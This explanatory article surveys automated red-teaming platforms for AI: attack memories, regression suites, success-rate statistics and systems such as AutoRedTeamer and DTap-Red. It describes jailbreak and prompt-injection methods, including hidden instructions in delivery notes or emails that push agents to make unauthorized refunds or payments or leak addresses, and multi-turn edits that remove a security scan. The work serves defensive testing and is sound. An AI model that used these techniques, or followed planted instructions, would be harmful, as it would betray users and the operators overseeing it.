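# Automated and adaptive testing platforms for AI: reusing past test results and finding new attack patterns

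## What a continuous test platform does and what it keeps between runs

A continuous test platform for AI is software that attacks an AI system, records which attacks worked, and tests the system again whenever it changes. It is based on red teaming, which means deliberately attacking a system, with its owner's consent, to find its failures before others do. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines red teaming slightly more broadly, as a structured testing effort, often adversarial, that looks for flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system. Repeated testing matters because a system that passed its tests last month may fail them after its owner switches to a newer model, connects another tool or rewords the instructions. For that reason, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a guide to building agents (models that act through tools such as email or a database), recommends making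 red teaming part of every deployment.

### The basic terms

The target is the model or application under test, in one stated version and configuration. A test case is one trial against the target, consisting of an input or scenario, a goal for the attacker, and a rule for deciding whether the target failed. Many test cases can share an attack pattern, which is a general way of causing failure, such as splitting a forbidden request into harmless-looking pieces.

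Jailbreaks and prompt injections are two very common kinds of attack. A jailbreak is an input that a user writes to get a model to give help it should refuse. A prompt injection is text or an image that makes a model follow instructions from a source it should not obey. The user is the attacker in a jailbreak but often the victim of a prompt injection, because an outsider has planted instructions in a web page or email that the model later reads. NIST calls this indirect prompt injection, and uses "direct" when a user tries to override the application's own instructions. Both forms of prompt injection exploit the way an application combines trusted instructions and untrusted content in a single prompt.

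The judge is the program, model or person that decides whether a trial was a failure. Its verdicts give the attack success rate:

ASR = successes / N

Here N is the number of test cases, and a case counts as a success if the attack worked within a stated number of tries. The success rate is close to meaningless without the number of tries, because an attack with a 7% chance of working on each independent try has about a 52% chance of working at least once in ten tries.

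### One round of testing

Suppose an online shop runs a customer-service agent that reads customers' messages, looks up their orders and can refund up to $100 without staff approval. The shop wants to prevent refunds above that limit and keep customers from learning each other's addresses.

Staff write a few of the platform's initial test cases, public collections supply some more, and an attacker model writes most of them. The cases include customers who claim that a manager has already agreed, delivery notes with hidden instructions, and requests spread over a dozen friendly messages. Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* describes how one operator used an agent from the security firm Dreadnode to turn plain-language goals into 674 executed attacks in roughly three hours. The attacks had an 85% success rate, but the target was Llama Scout, a mid-size open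 model from April 2025, so that rate is weak evidence about current frontier systems. Even so, a team that can run hundreds of attacks in an afternoon has no reason to wait for an annual or quarterly engagement.

The platform runs each case against a copy of the shop's agent with fake tools. The fake refund tool logs the call and returns a plausible answer without moving any money. A short program can then check the refund log against the limit, and the shop uses a language model to check the transcripts for addresses. If 14 of 200 attacks succeed, the attack success rate (ASR) is 7%.

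The platform stores all 200 trials, and engineers fix what they can. For refunds, the reliable fix is to move the $100 limit from the agent's written instructions into the refund tool's code, where no message can override it. For addresses, they may have to reword the instructions or retrain the model, and then nobody knows exactly what else has changed in the agent's behavior. So the platform re-runs the 14 attacks that worked and the 186 that did not. It also runs some ordinary requests, because an agent that refuses every refund would pass all the refund attacks. The platform adds the 14 successful attacks to its regression suite, a stored set of test cases, many of them past failures, that it runs after each change. The attacker model then writes new cases, some similar to the old failures and some very different.

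Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *CART*, built a working loop of this kind at Microsoft Research. It uses three separate models as attacker, target and judge. In each round, the system reads the summary of past results and picks a risk category and a strategy, often starting from a public benchmark case. The attacker writes a test, the target answers or acts, the judge scores the outcome, and the system saves the full record before the next round. The team ran 1,000 rounds on text-only targets and 3,200 on agents, using seven 2026 models including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and compared the results with sending the benchmark cases unchanged. Every target that had a baseline failed more often under the adaptive loop. The gap was widest for agents, where the unchanged cases exposed almost no failures.

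A loop that keeps returning to weak spots raises its measured failure rate by design, and Zhang and colleagues warn against reading their figures as the frequency of failure in real use. The figures also depend heavily on which model attacks. With Kimi K2.6 as the fixed target, the team rotated seven models through the attacker and judge roles, and the measured failure rate ranged from 8.1% to 77%. The choice of attacker accounted for 73.9% of the variation and the choice of judge for 5.6%. The shop's 7% therefore depends on its agent, attacker model and judge, and changing any of them can change it.

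### Four ways to keep experience

After each round, the platform has transcripts of the tests, and how it can use them next time depends on the form in which it keeps them. *Agent Hacks Agents* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) sorts automated red-teaming methods by what they retain: prompts, archives of attacks, strategies, memories, toolboxes, whole attack programs, or the attacker model's learned behaviour. Most of these can be grouped into four forms.

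The simplest thing a platform can keep between runs is the raw test case, which avoids having to find the same failure twice. *REPRO* (2026) describes an automated attack system that stores its successful attacks, indexes them by category and replays them against later versions of the target. The system uses a median of 24 queries to the target for each harmful behaviour tested, few enough to run it on every update.

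For an agent, however, the attacker's message alone is not enough of a record. The *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026), from the security non-profit OWASP, emphasises reproducible findings, and *Chronicle* (2026), which deals with turning recorded agent incidents into tests, explains why agents make reproduction difficult. A model's output can vary even at the setting that should remove randomness. Tools read outside data that has since changed, so the order behind the wrongful refund may now be closed. Retries alter how many times a step runs. *Chronicle* proposes recording what every model and tool returned, then playing most of that record back while new code runs only at chosen points. On six recorded failures, tests of this kind flagged every unrepaired version and accepted the repaired ones. Although six is a small number, storing the whole run seems sensible.

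Success statistics are counts of how often each kind of attack has worked, and they save tests by directing them towards likely failures. Zhang and colleagues use a rule called Thompson sampling. For each category, with f failures in n tests, their system draws a random number from the distribution Beta(f + 1, n − f + 1), then tests the category with the highest draw. Suppose the shop has seen 8 failures in 20 refund tests and 1 in 40 address tests, and has just added a tool for changing delivery details, which has not been tested. Refund draws will cluster around 0.41 and address draws around 0.05. Draws for the new tool can fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so the system picks it nearly six times in ten. The rule therefore directs most tests to categories that are unknown or known to be weak, and hardly any to those that have held up. However, the counts don't help in working out how to attack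 a category.

A written strategy describes a method and the conditions under which it works, so testers don't have to reinvent the method for each new case. AutoRedTeamer, a 2025 system, keeps a library of attacks and a record of which combinations worked. Mao and colleagues go further and store an explanation. In their example, an attacker takes six turns with a coding agent, each a routine edit to a configuration file, and together the edits remove the security scan from the software's build process. Most methods would keep the six messages. If those messages fail on the next version, testers cannot tell whether the weakness is gone or the messages just don't suit that version. Mao and colleagues instead record the mechanism, which is that individually harmless edits can together remove a control. They also record the condition the mechanism needs and the observation that would refute it.

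They tested this on two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, running three different 2026 models, with one attempt at each unseen case. Attacks built from the stored explanations succeeded 47.0% of the time, against 32.8% for the best of five rival forms of stored knowledge. The benchmarks' published attacks, replayed unchanged, succeeded about 37% of the time on average. That is better than all five rivals, and on one of the three benchmarks they slightly beat the explanations, though they had the advantage of coming with the benchmarks. It seems that a raw test case is hard to improve on where one exists for the situation, and that the explanation is useful when the situation is new.

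A platform can also store experience from past runs in the weights of a trained attacker model, which are the numbers that training adjusts. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) presents a red-teaming model of this kind. Because the attacker starts out skilled, it avoids much of the searching and prompting at test time. However, nobody can tell which weaknesses the weights encode by reading them, so a team with a trained attacker still needs the stored cases.

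### Where the idea came from

Software engineers have worked this way for decades. In regression testing, an engineer who fixes a bug also writes a test that fails on the old code and passes on the new, and the team runs it after every later change. In fuzzing, which dates from the late 1980s, a program feeds another program huge numbers of random or malformed inputs and checks for crashes. Many modern fuzzers save the inputs that reached new parts of the code and mutate them to create more tests, so the saved inputs act as a primitive attack memory.

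Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Dynabench*, applied the cycle to language models, with people as the attackers. On their web platform, volunteers and paid workers wrote examples to fool the current model, and other people checked that the examples were fair. Developers then trained a new model on the results and opened another round. The hate-speech task went through four rounds and 41,255 examples, and the models of the day got 43.9% of them wrong. Because workers chased the newest weakness, each new model could forget what its predecessors had learned, and progress could become circular. Kiela and colleagues therefore recommended evaluating models on the examples from every round, just as software developers keep their old tests when they write new ones. The method was slow and fairly expensive. A round could take months, and a validated example in an earlier, similar project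 cost about a dollar.

In *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models*, Ribeiro and Lundberg (2022) present AdaTest, a tool that uses a language model to write tests and a person to guide it. AdaTest organizes tests in a tree of topics. Each test pairs an input with an expectation, for instance that a sentiment classifier should not label "I am a racial minority" as negative. The tool puts about seven tests from one topic into a prompt for GPT-3, collects between 25 and 150 proposed tests, runs them all on the target and sorts them by how badly the target did. The person looks only at the top few, discards those whose expectation is wrong, and files the rest under the topic or a new subtopic. AdaTest draws on the kept tests for its next prompt, so the proposals move towards real failures even when the first tests all pass.

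In the main user study, ten people with a background in machine learning had eight minutes per task to find failures in a commercial sentiment classifier and in GPT-2. They found about five times as many per minute with AdaTest as with CheckList, then the leading manual method. Another 24 people without technical training found about ten times as many with AdaTest as with an improved Dynabench-style interface. The second ratio may overstate AdaTest's advantage, because everyone used the Dynabench-style interface first and could have learned from it. Ribeiro and Lundberg estimate that this effect accounts for a factor of 2.5 at most. These are dated results on small classifiers and early text generators, and it is unclear how far the ratios would carry over to a modern agent.

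The test tree has stayed useful longer than the scores. Ribeiro and Lundberg built a tree by testing Microsoft's sentiment classifier, then ran it on Google's. Most topics exposed failures immediately. The immigration topic exposed none until one round of newly proposed tests found some. Old tests served as a starting point for new ones even when the new target did a different task, such as translation.

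They also ran into a problem that later platforms have had to face. They repaired a model that read neutral statements about immigration as negative by training it on the failed tests, and it began to call nearly every statement about immigration neutral, including hostile ones. Re-running the old tests would not have revealed this, because the model now passed them, and a test used in training is a weak check on the model afterwards. Only new tests aimed at the repaired model found the fault. Repeating the cycle of testing and repair still helped in practice. Microsoft's *Partnering people with large language models to find and fix bugs* reports that one team spent three months on a model that spots tasks in meeting notes and reached an F1 score (a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms, with 1 as perfect) of 0.66. Four hours with AdaTest raised it to 0.77 on the same unseen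 data.

### The other kind of adaptive testing

"Adaptive testing" has an older meaning in education, and researchers now apply that to AI models as well. Computerised adaptive testing picks exam questions to measure ability with as few of them as possible. *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (2026) sets out the usual model, in which the chance of a correct answer is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

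where θ is the test-taker's ability, b the difficulty of the question, and a how sharply questions separate strong from weak. In *Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), which applies the method to medical questions, the program draws a first question at random and re-estimates θ after each answer. It then picks the unused question that carries the most information at that estimate, and it can stop once the standard error falls below a set threshold.

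Under this formula, a question carries the most information when P is one half. A question the model almost always gets wrong is therefore nearly useless for measuring its ability, but a red team hopes to find attacks that work almost every time. The exam program also chooses from a bank of existing questions with known difficulty estimates, while a red-teaming platform has to write new ones.

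## Re-running earlier failures after every change

The online shop's regression suite began with the 14 attacks that had worked on its customer-service agent. These attacks are useful for regression testing only if the platform can repeat them and tell whether the outcome has changed. This is difficult because an agent's behavior varies from run to run. According to *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026), the random parts of a run need to be controlled, replayed or at least logged, and current testing frameworks give developers little help with this.

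### What each record holds

Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, a framework for regression testing of agents, defines an agent as a combination of its prompt, its tools, its language model (including the version and sampling settings) and the code that controls the order of steps. Changing any of these produces a new target. If the shop recorded only the model's name, it could not work out why an attack succeeded in May and failed in June. A full record for one refund attack might look like this:

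| Field | Example | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Exact input | The customer's message and the delivery note with its hidden instruction, down to invisible characters | Repeating the attack |
| Target version | Release 8 of the agent, the model's full identifier, date and time | Knowing what failed |
| System prompt | The developer's standing instructions to the model, word for word | Spotting a reworded rule |
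| Tools | Descriptions, permissions and the answers the fake tools gave | Rebuilding the situation |
| Sampling settings | Temperature (how much randomness the model uses) and reasoning effort | Making tries comparable |
| Full transcript | Every message, tool call and result, in order | Checking the verdict later |
| Judge version | Refund-log check, version 3 | Separating a change in the agent from a change in the marking |
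| Verdict | Attack worked in 6 of 10 tries | Comparing with later runs |
| Attack pattern | Hidden instruction in third-party text | Grouping similar cases |

Each re-run test should count how often an attack succeeds over several attempts, because many attacks work only some of the time. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. When the organizers re-ran a selection of the successful attacks, many failed on the same model they had originally beaten. Every attack in such a selection is there because it worked once, so a drop from 100% to 50% on a new version may not reflect any change in the model. The fair baseline is the attack's success rate when testers re-run it on the old version.

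Ten failed attempts do not prove that a fix worked, because an attack that still succeeds one time in ten has a 35% chance of failing all ten times.

The pass rule should depend on whether the harm occurs, regardless of the output's wording. *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) recommends checking new outputs for broken constraints, such as a weakened refusal or a leaked identifier, without requiring the same text as before. For the shop, that means checking whether a refund above $100 went through, even if the agent declined it in the chat.

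Bhardwaj points out that full transcripts also let a team apply many new checks to stored runs without paying for new model calls. If the shop decides next year that phone numbers are private too, a program can search the old transcripts for them. That would show what earlier releases did, but the shop would still have to run the current release to test it.

### What should trigger a run

Zhou's triggers for re-running the tests are a new model or provider version, a change to the prompt templates or the way the system ranks retrieved documents, and a major update to the documents themselves. Document updates matter because a new page can contain hidden instructions or push the refund policy out of the search results. For an agent, the list should also include any new or altered tool and any change to the filters that screen its inputs and outputs. When the shop adds its tool for changing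 delivery details, a previously harmless hidden instruction may be able to redirect a parcel. Loosening a filter to reduce false alarms can let old attacks succeed again.

Providers sometimes alter a hosted model without changing its version name, a problem that *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) addresses. The paper cites three bugs in 2025 that degraded Claude Sonnet 4 while its interface stayed the same. In the paper's small trial, a database function written by that model passed every test one day and failed a safe-encoding test the next. Each prompt was run only three to five times, so chance could explain the difference. Still, a team that uses a hosted model should probably run its test suite on a schedule as well as after its own changes, and log the model identifier and time of each run.

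Chishti and colleagues also recommend scoring each category of risk separately, because an average can hide a fall in one of them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), which covers the model's August update, includes an example. OpenAI re-ran its safety tests and compared the results with those of ChatGPT's previous default model. In simulated conversations about self-harm, the share of acceptable responses fell from 96.7% to 90.1%, a statistically significant drop, while scores for mental health and emotional reliance stayed roughly level. OpenAI still released the update, because its experiments with live users had not shown the same decline, and said it would keep monitoring.

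### A release gate in practice

Maiorano (2026), in *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate*, followed a suite of this kind through four weeks of real development. The suite tested a marketing-analytics assistant that the company was using internally before launch, made of eight agents running on Gemini 2.5 Flash. It ran after every code change merged into the main version, and the study covers 38 runs over more than 20 releases.

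The gate had five requirements:

- at least 80% of test cases completed without a detected fault
- context kept in at least 90% of multi-turn research tests
- 95% of responses within 15 seconds
- at least 95% of safety tests passed
- sources cited in at least 80% of the answers that needed them

A build that met all five targets received a PROMOTE decision. A build with any score below 70% of its target received a ROLLBACK. Any other build received a HOLD and went to the engineers for review.

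The gate promoted 36 builds, rolled back two and held none. Both rollbacks came in the first two runs, when the assistant cited sources in only 50% of the answers that needed them. Without the citation requirement, both builds would have passed. Maiorano takes this as evidence that the requirement detects severe regressions, but the evidence is fairly weak, because the series had no earlier good build for these two to have regressed from, and nothing except the citation requirement showed that they were bad.

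The gate's verdicts also did not match people's very well. Two people judged 60 answers without seeing the gate's decisions. One agreed with the gate slightly more often than chance, and the other no more often than chance. This was partly because the gate had failed 16 of the answers for slowness, which a reader cannot see in the text. But a language-model judge also rejected 9 of the 40 answers that the gate had passed, for faults such as invented product features and sentences that stopped halfway.

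A suite of past attacks would need different thresholds. A 95% safety requirement lets a build through when one safety test in twenty fails, and that test could be for the refund attack that the shop fixed last month. Chishti and colleagues give an example of a stricter rule, which requires a 95% pass rate for ordinary backend code but allows no security violations. The shop could likewise block a release whenever a serious old failure returns and let a person decide on minor ones.

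### How the suite grows

Maiorano's question bank grew from 59 tests to 133 during the study. New tests came from internal use, reviews of builds the gate had held or rolled back, and attacks the team wrote. There were only two rollbacks and no holds, so the reviews can't have supplied many. Each extra test added about six seconds to a run, and running all 133 took around 13 minutes.

Maiorano warns of two problems with a growing test bank. Test drift happens when the system gains behavior that the old tests don't cover, as when the shop adds a delivery tool but keeps testing only refunds. Test overfitting happens when people write tests around answers the system already gets right, so the suite always passes. As a safeguard, Maiorano sorted the tests into four tiers: ordinary tasks, complex multi-step tasks, questions designed to elicit invented answers, and attacks. Tests drawn from real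 use are mostly ordinary tasks, so the team added harder ones.

As the bank grew, the task success rate gradually declined, though it never fell below 91.5%. Maiorano thinks this happened because the new tests were harder and nobody had designed them for the assistant to pass. That is plausible, but the rate would also have fallen if the assistant had got worse. Maiorano concedes that only a fixed set of tests could distinguish between the two explanations.

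For attacks, Zhou has the team sort the successful ones first and turn only some of them into reproducible tests. Similarly, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) commits the company to reproducing each jailbreak reported after release, putting a fix in place and testing again. Reproducing the failure first is worthwhile because an attack that worked only once, or a judge's mistake, would otherwise stay in the suite and cost money at every run.

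### Telling a new fault from an old one

Suppose the attacker model finds a new way to make release 8 of the shop's agent reveal another customer's address. It's tempting to blame release 8. But the fault may have been there for months without a test to expose it, as Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, caution. To find out, the shop can run the new test on earlier releases, with the same judge and the same number of tries. These are three invented results:

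| Successes in 10 tries | Release 5 | Release 6 | Release 7 | Release 8 | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 0 | 0 | 6 | 7 | The fault arrived with release 7 |
| Attack B | 6 | 5 | 7 | 6 | An old fault, newly discovered |
| Attack C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Too few tries to tell |

For attack A, engineers should look at what changed between releases 6 and 7. If both the model and the prompt changed, they can pair the new model with the old prompt and see whether the attack still works. For attack B, nothing has got worse, but customers may have been exposed since release 5 or earlier, so the shop should search its logs. Attack C needs more tries and a statistical test.

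Gong and colleagues recommend reporting the number of newly discovered failures separately from the change in risk. If the platform finds 30 new attacks in a month, the attacker may have improved while the agent stayed the same.

OpenAI ran a back-test of this kind by replaying attacks from the training of GPT-Red, its red-teaming model, on earlier GPT models. The attacks worked up to nearly twice as often on the earlier GPT-5 models, which had evidently been vulnerable to them before GPT-Red existed. Back-testing can also track one attack pattern across versions. OpenAI reports that attacks imitating the target's own reasoning, so that it mistakes the attacker's text for its own thoughts, succeeded more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 and less than 10% on GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model.

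Comparing two versions of a model on replayed attacks tends to favor the version that did not supply the attacks. Dziemian and colleagues replayed 2,679 successful competition attacks, and 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro against 16% on the newer Gemini 3 Pro. Some of those attacks were included because they had already worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but none were chosen for working on Gemini 3 Pro. The bias is small in this case, because the organizers took at most nine attacks per model from each of 41 scenarios, so at most 369 came from Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even if all 369 had worked again, Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate on the remaining attacks would have been about 36%.

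Back-testing requires old versions that still run. The shop can keep its own prompts, tool code and document index, but it loses access to a hosted model when the provider retires it, so it should run each new attack on the previous model while that model is still available.

A team can also search for inputs on which two versions behave differently. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Differential Metamorphic Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (Yousefizadeh, Gu and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to driving software in a simulator. Its program evolved road scenarios to widen the gap in safety violations between the two versions, and it found a greater number of distinct, severe differences than simpler search methods did. This kind of search could reveal problems caused by an update that re-running stored failures would miss.

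### Grouping, sampling and retiring cases

A suite that only grows will eventually cost too much to run after every change. Suppose the shop has 600 cases and tries each one ten times, at five cents a try:

600 cases × 10 tries × $0.05 = $300 a run

If the cases fall into 40 groups and the platform runs five from each, the cost drops by two thirds:

40 groups × 5 cases × 10 tries × $0.05 = $100 a run

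With 20 changes a month, that is $2,000 instead of $6,000. Five cents is realistic for short conversations, since Bhardwaj ran 7,605 trials on simple agents for $227, or about three cents each. But Bhardwaj puts a complex run on a frontier model at $5 to $15, so running the full suite once would cost $30,000 to $90,000. One of Bhardwaj's ways to save money is a sequential test, which stops repeating a case once the evidence is clear enough. It cut trials by 78%.

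Cases belong in the same group if they use the same attack pattern on the same tool to cause the same harm. Software can help by finding near-duplicates. Dziemian and colleagues converted each successful attack into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and linked attacks whose vectors were very similar. The largest cluster contained 63 nearly identical attacks, all by one participant. Together, they worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Running all 63 every time would be wasteful, but keeping only one would drop 20 scenarios. A sample should therefore include different scenarios even where the wording barely changes.

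The cheaper run can miss a failure that an update has reopened. The shop's groups average 15 cases, so if an update reopens one case, a random draw of five has a one-in-three chance of including it. If that attack works on only one try in ten, the chance of catching it in a given run is about 22%, compared with 65% for the full suite. If the platform always picks the same five cases and the reopened one isn't among them, it will never catch the failure. The shop should therefore draw a new sample each time and include the most serious past failures in every run. Before a major release or a change of model, it should run the full suite for $300.

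Deciding when to retire a case is harder. Some cases are clearly obsolete because the shop has removed the tool, changed the rule or found that the original verdict was wrong. The decision is less clear for cases that the agent has passed for months. On OpenAI's test of known prompt injections in connected apps, GPT-5.3 Instant, two versions of GPT-5.5 Instant and the August version of GPT-5.6 Sol all scored between 99.8% and 100%. A test like that can no longer show which version is better, but it would still reveal a serious regression. Maiorano kept the context requirement for this reason, although the assistant had scored 100% on it in all 38 runs.

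When OpenAI's older tests of disallowed content became too easy, the company introduced a harder set built around cases that its existing models had handled badly. The shop could also build a harder set this way, and move cases that have passed for a long time to a monthly run. Deleting them would be riskier, because a later update could bring back an old weakness and no test would reveal it.

### Replayed and fresh attacks on GPT-5.6

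A model that passes every stored test may still fail against new attacks. When OpenAI replayed the human-written attacks from the 2025 competition against GPT-5.6, the model resisted all of them. The judge recorded one success, but people who checked it found that the judge was wrong. OpenAI also ran GPT-Red in the same scenarios, where it could write new attacks, try them on the model and revise them. Some of these attacks succeeded, though in fewer than 4% of attempts.

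The two tests differ in more than the age of the attacks. The competitors wrote theirs for earlier models, while GPT-Red, a very strong attacker, could tailor its attacks to GPT-5.6. OpenAI also left out the safeguards that surround the model in its products, so a real attacker would probably succeed less often. But GPT-5.6 had trained on GPT-Red's attacks, and an attacker with an unfamiliar style might do better than GPT-Red did.

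A perfect replay score can also mean that developers have fitted the model to the test. OpenAI warns that models trained on a limited set of attacks quickly overfit to them and stay vulnerable to attackers who adapt. It lists the competition attacks among its held-out tests, which it keeps out of training, although the organizers had given each partner lab the attacks on its own models. Dziemian and colleagues note that adaptive attacks have easily beaten defenses that reported a 0% attack success rate on fixed tests. They expect their own collection to go out of date too, and plan to update it every quarter through competitions with new scenarios and the latest models.

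## Carrying attack knowledge from one round to the next

Replaying old attacks shows whether old weaknesses have returned, but past results can also help a platform write and choose new attacks. To use them this way, the platform needs an attack memory, a record of which attacks worked on which targets.

Suppose the online shop has records of 5,000 old trials when release 9 of its customer-service agent is ready, and it can run 200 new attacks. A good memory should help it choose those 200 well. Existing systems keep successful prompts, descriptions of methods, full transcripts, success rates or a short written guide, and each can mislead the attacker in a different way.

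### Prompts, strategies and transcripts

The memory design of GPTFuzzer, which Yu, Lin and colleagues published in 2023, is based on software fuzzing. The program starts with a pool of human-written jailbreak templates, each with a gap for a forbidden request. In every round it picks one template, called a seed, and has a language model shorten it, rephrase it or cross it with another. It then fills the gap and sends the result to the target. If the judge marks the attack as successful, the altered template joins the pool and can be picked as a seed in later rounds; otherwise the program discards it. Over time the pool fills with variants that work on the target, but the program doesn't record why they work. If the developer blocks one style of template, a whole family of seeds may stop working at once.

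Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) built *AutoDAN-Turbo*, which first appeared in 2024, to discover jailbreak strategies automatically, because people still had to design most of them by hand. When a later attempt at the same request scores higher than an earlier one, a language model describes what changed. The system stores that description as a strategy, filed under the target's earlier answer. The next time the target gives a similar answer, the attacker looks up what helped before. For example, if the shop's agent refused a refund by quoting company policy, an attacker of this kind would look for strategies that had worked after similar refusals.

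Guo, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *RedCodeAgent*, went back to storing whole cases, this time for attacks on coding agents. Each record contains the risk being tested, the full exchange with the target, every attack tool the attacker used, its reason for choosing that tool, the time the tool took, and the attacker's own reflections afterwards. The system stores only successes. When a new task arrives, it converts the descriptions of the old and new tasks into vectors and gives each record a score:

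score = similarity of risk scenario + similarity of description − ρ × length of the exchange

The attacker then reads the records with the highest scores. The constant ρ sets the penalty for long attacks. With ρ at 0.02, a record with similarities of 0.90 and 0.80 and a length of 10 scores 1.50. A closer match, with similarities of 0.95 and 0.90 but a length of 25, scores only 1.35. The penalty therefore steers the attacker towards shorter attacks, which are easier to repeat. The formula doesn't measure whether the old attack will work on the new task.

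### AutoRedTeamer's three memories

*AutoRedTeamer* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) stores both past test cases and statistics about attacks. A long-term memory holds earlier test cases and the attacks chosen for them. A metrics memory records each attack's success rate, how many queries it takes and how many times the system has used it. A short-term memory lists the attacks already applied to the current case.

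For a new case, the system looks up similar past cases and the attacks that worked on them. A language model reads these along with the metrics, picks an attack and explains its choice. If the attack fails, the model picks another that should complement those already in the short-term memory. The system also records which sequences of attacks succeed, since a disguise that fails alone may work combined with a persuasive story. A separate agent adds attacks it finds in research papers.

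To measure what the memory contributed, Zhou and colleagues removed it and tested the attacker on GPT-4o. The attack success rate fell from 69% to 43%, and the average number of model calls per case rose from 16 to 24. When the system picked attacks at random, the success rate was 12%. So the language model could choose attacks fairly well from general knowledge, and the memory added 26 percentage points to the success rate.

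The team also compared AutoRedTeamer with other methods on 240 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. All four targets date from before 2025, so the scores are history:

| Target | AutoRedTeamer ASR | AutoDAN-Turbo ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 82% | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 69% | 76% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 96% | 96% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28% | 2% |

According to the caption to these results in the March 2025 preprint, the method has a higher success rate at a lower cost on every model. That is wrong for GPT-4o, where AutoDAN-Turbo did better, and for Mixtral, where they tied. The abstract of Zhou and colleagues' version for NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, is more careful, reporting a 20% higher success rate on Llama-3.1-70B only. That fits 82% against 67% if the 20% is a relative increase.

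Whether AutoRedTeamer or AutoDAN-Turbo uses fewer model calls overall depends on how much testing a team does. AutoRedTeamer needed 82 calls to prepare its attacks, while AutoDAN-Turbo needed 60,000 to build its library. Once the library existed, AutoDAN-Turbo used fewer calls per case on every target except Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On GPT-4o it used 6 calls per case and AutoRedTeamer used 16, so AutoDAN-Turbo's total would be lower after about 6,000 cases.

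Zhou and colleagues also tested the best attack combinations from the Llama memory on the whole benchmark, because the recorded success rates might not hold for all prompts. Any system that records success rates while choosing its attacks has this problem, since an attack used only on easy cases will look stronger than it is. The best pair, a human-written jailbreak and a method that disguises words as ASCII art, succeeded on 83% of the benchmark, about the same as the full system's 82%. On that target, much of the memory's value may have come from finding one good combination.

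### DTap-Red and memory for agents

Attacks on agents vary more than attacks on chat models, because an attacker may be able to plant text in an email, a tool's description or a shared document. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) simulates more than 50 services, including Gmail, Slack and PayPal, which testers can reset to an exact starting state. The platform's attacker, DTap-Red, tries to make an agent achieve a given harmful goal, such as sending an unauthorized payment. After each attempt, a program checks the simulated service to see whether, for instance, the payment went through. If the attack failed, a language model reads the transcript and suggests a change. The attack needs a different hiding place if the agent never opened the planted email, or different wording if the agent read the email and refused.

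DTap-Red's memory stores transcripts and general lessons from successful attacks, along with common ways of failing. It organizes them in three layers: risk category, harmful goal and what the attacker can access. Organizing by access would be useful to the shop because an attack hidden in a delivery note is relevant only when the simulated attacker can write delivery notes. A customer typing in the chat window may need another method.

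Some evidence also supports filing attacks by risk. In the customer-records part of the platform, Chen and colleagues found that faked email threads succeeded nearly every time in some risk categories, such as data theft, while other methods did better at getting the agent to spread misinformation. A single success rate for each method would not have shown this difference.

However, Chen and colleagues do not isolate the effect of the memory. Their two ablation studies, which test parts of a system separately, cover the number of attempts and the individual attack methods. In the customer-records tests, about 37% of attacks succeeded on the first attempt, more than 85% within three attempts and nearly all within ten. Feedback after each failure could explain all of this increase, so the increase is not evidence that the memory helps.

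### RedEvoAgent's single written skill

*RedEvoAgent* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) condenses its experience into one short document, called a skill, which ranks the available attack tools and explains when to switch or combine them. Zhang, Liu and colleagues object to giving an attacker whole transcripts, as RedCodeAgent does, because an old case may resemble the new one without being helpful. Transcripts also take up a lot of the attacker's limited context and are hard for people to check.

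The method needs three separate sets of test cases. For Agent Security Bench (ASB), a set of 400 attack scenarios for agents, the team used 80 cases for training, 40 for validation and 280 for the final test. The process runs as follows:

1. The system tries each of seven attack tools alone on the training cases and records its success rate.
2. The attacker works through the training cases, free to use any of the tools, while the system saves the transcripts.
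3. In each successful run, the system credits the last tool that the attacker used before the winning attempt.
4. A language model reads the transcripts in batches of eight and proposes changes to the skill. The system merges the proposals into at most six edits.
5. The attacker tries the revised skill on the validation cases. The system keeps the revision only if it scores higher than the current skill, and otherwise records it as a failed idea.

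The system repeats the revision for up to four rounds and collects new transcripts whenever it accepts a change. The crediting step is meant to break a feedback loop. An attacker may use one tool in almost every run, including runs that succeeded because of another tool. If the skill credited every tool in a successful run, it would recommend the overused tool, the attacker would use it even more, and the evidence for it would seem to grow.

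Zhang and colleagues compared the finished skill with no skill and with general advice written by people. The table shows results for two target models running in Claude Code. AgentHarm is a benchmark of harmful agent tasks, scored by the average share of each task's checks that the attacker satisfies. The ASB figures are attack success rates.

| Benchmark and target model | No skill | Human advice | Evolved skill |
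|---|---|---|---|
| ASB, MiniMax-M2.5 | 77.5% | 78.3% | 93.2% |
| ASB, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 96.4% | 96.4% | 99.3% |
| AgentHarm, MiniMax-M2.5 | 15.4% | 13.1% | 20.8% |
| AgentHarm, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 34.3% | 40.5% | 74.3% |

With Codex in place of Claude Code, the skill added 2 to 15 percentage points. It also saved effort in every setting. In the first row of the table, for example, the average number of tool calls per case fell from 3.0 to 1.8.

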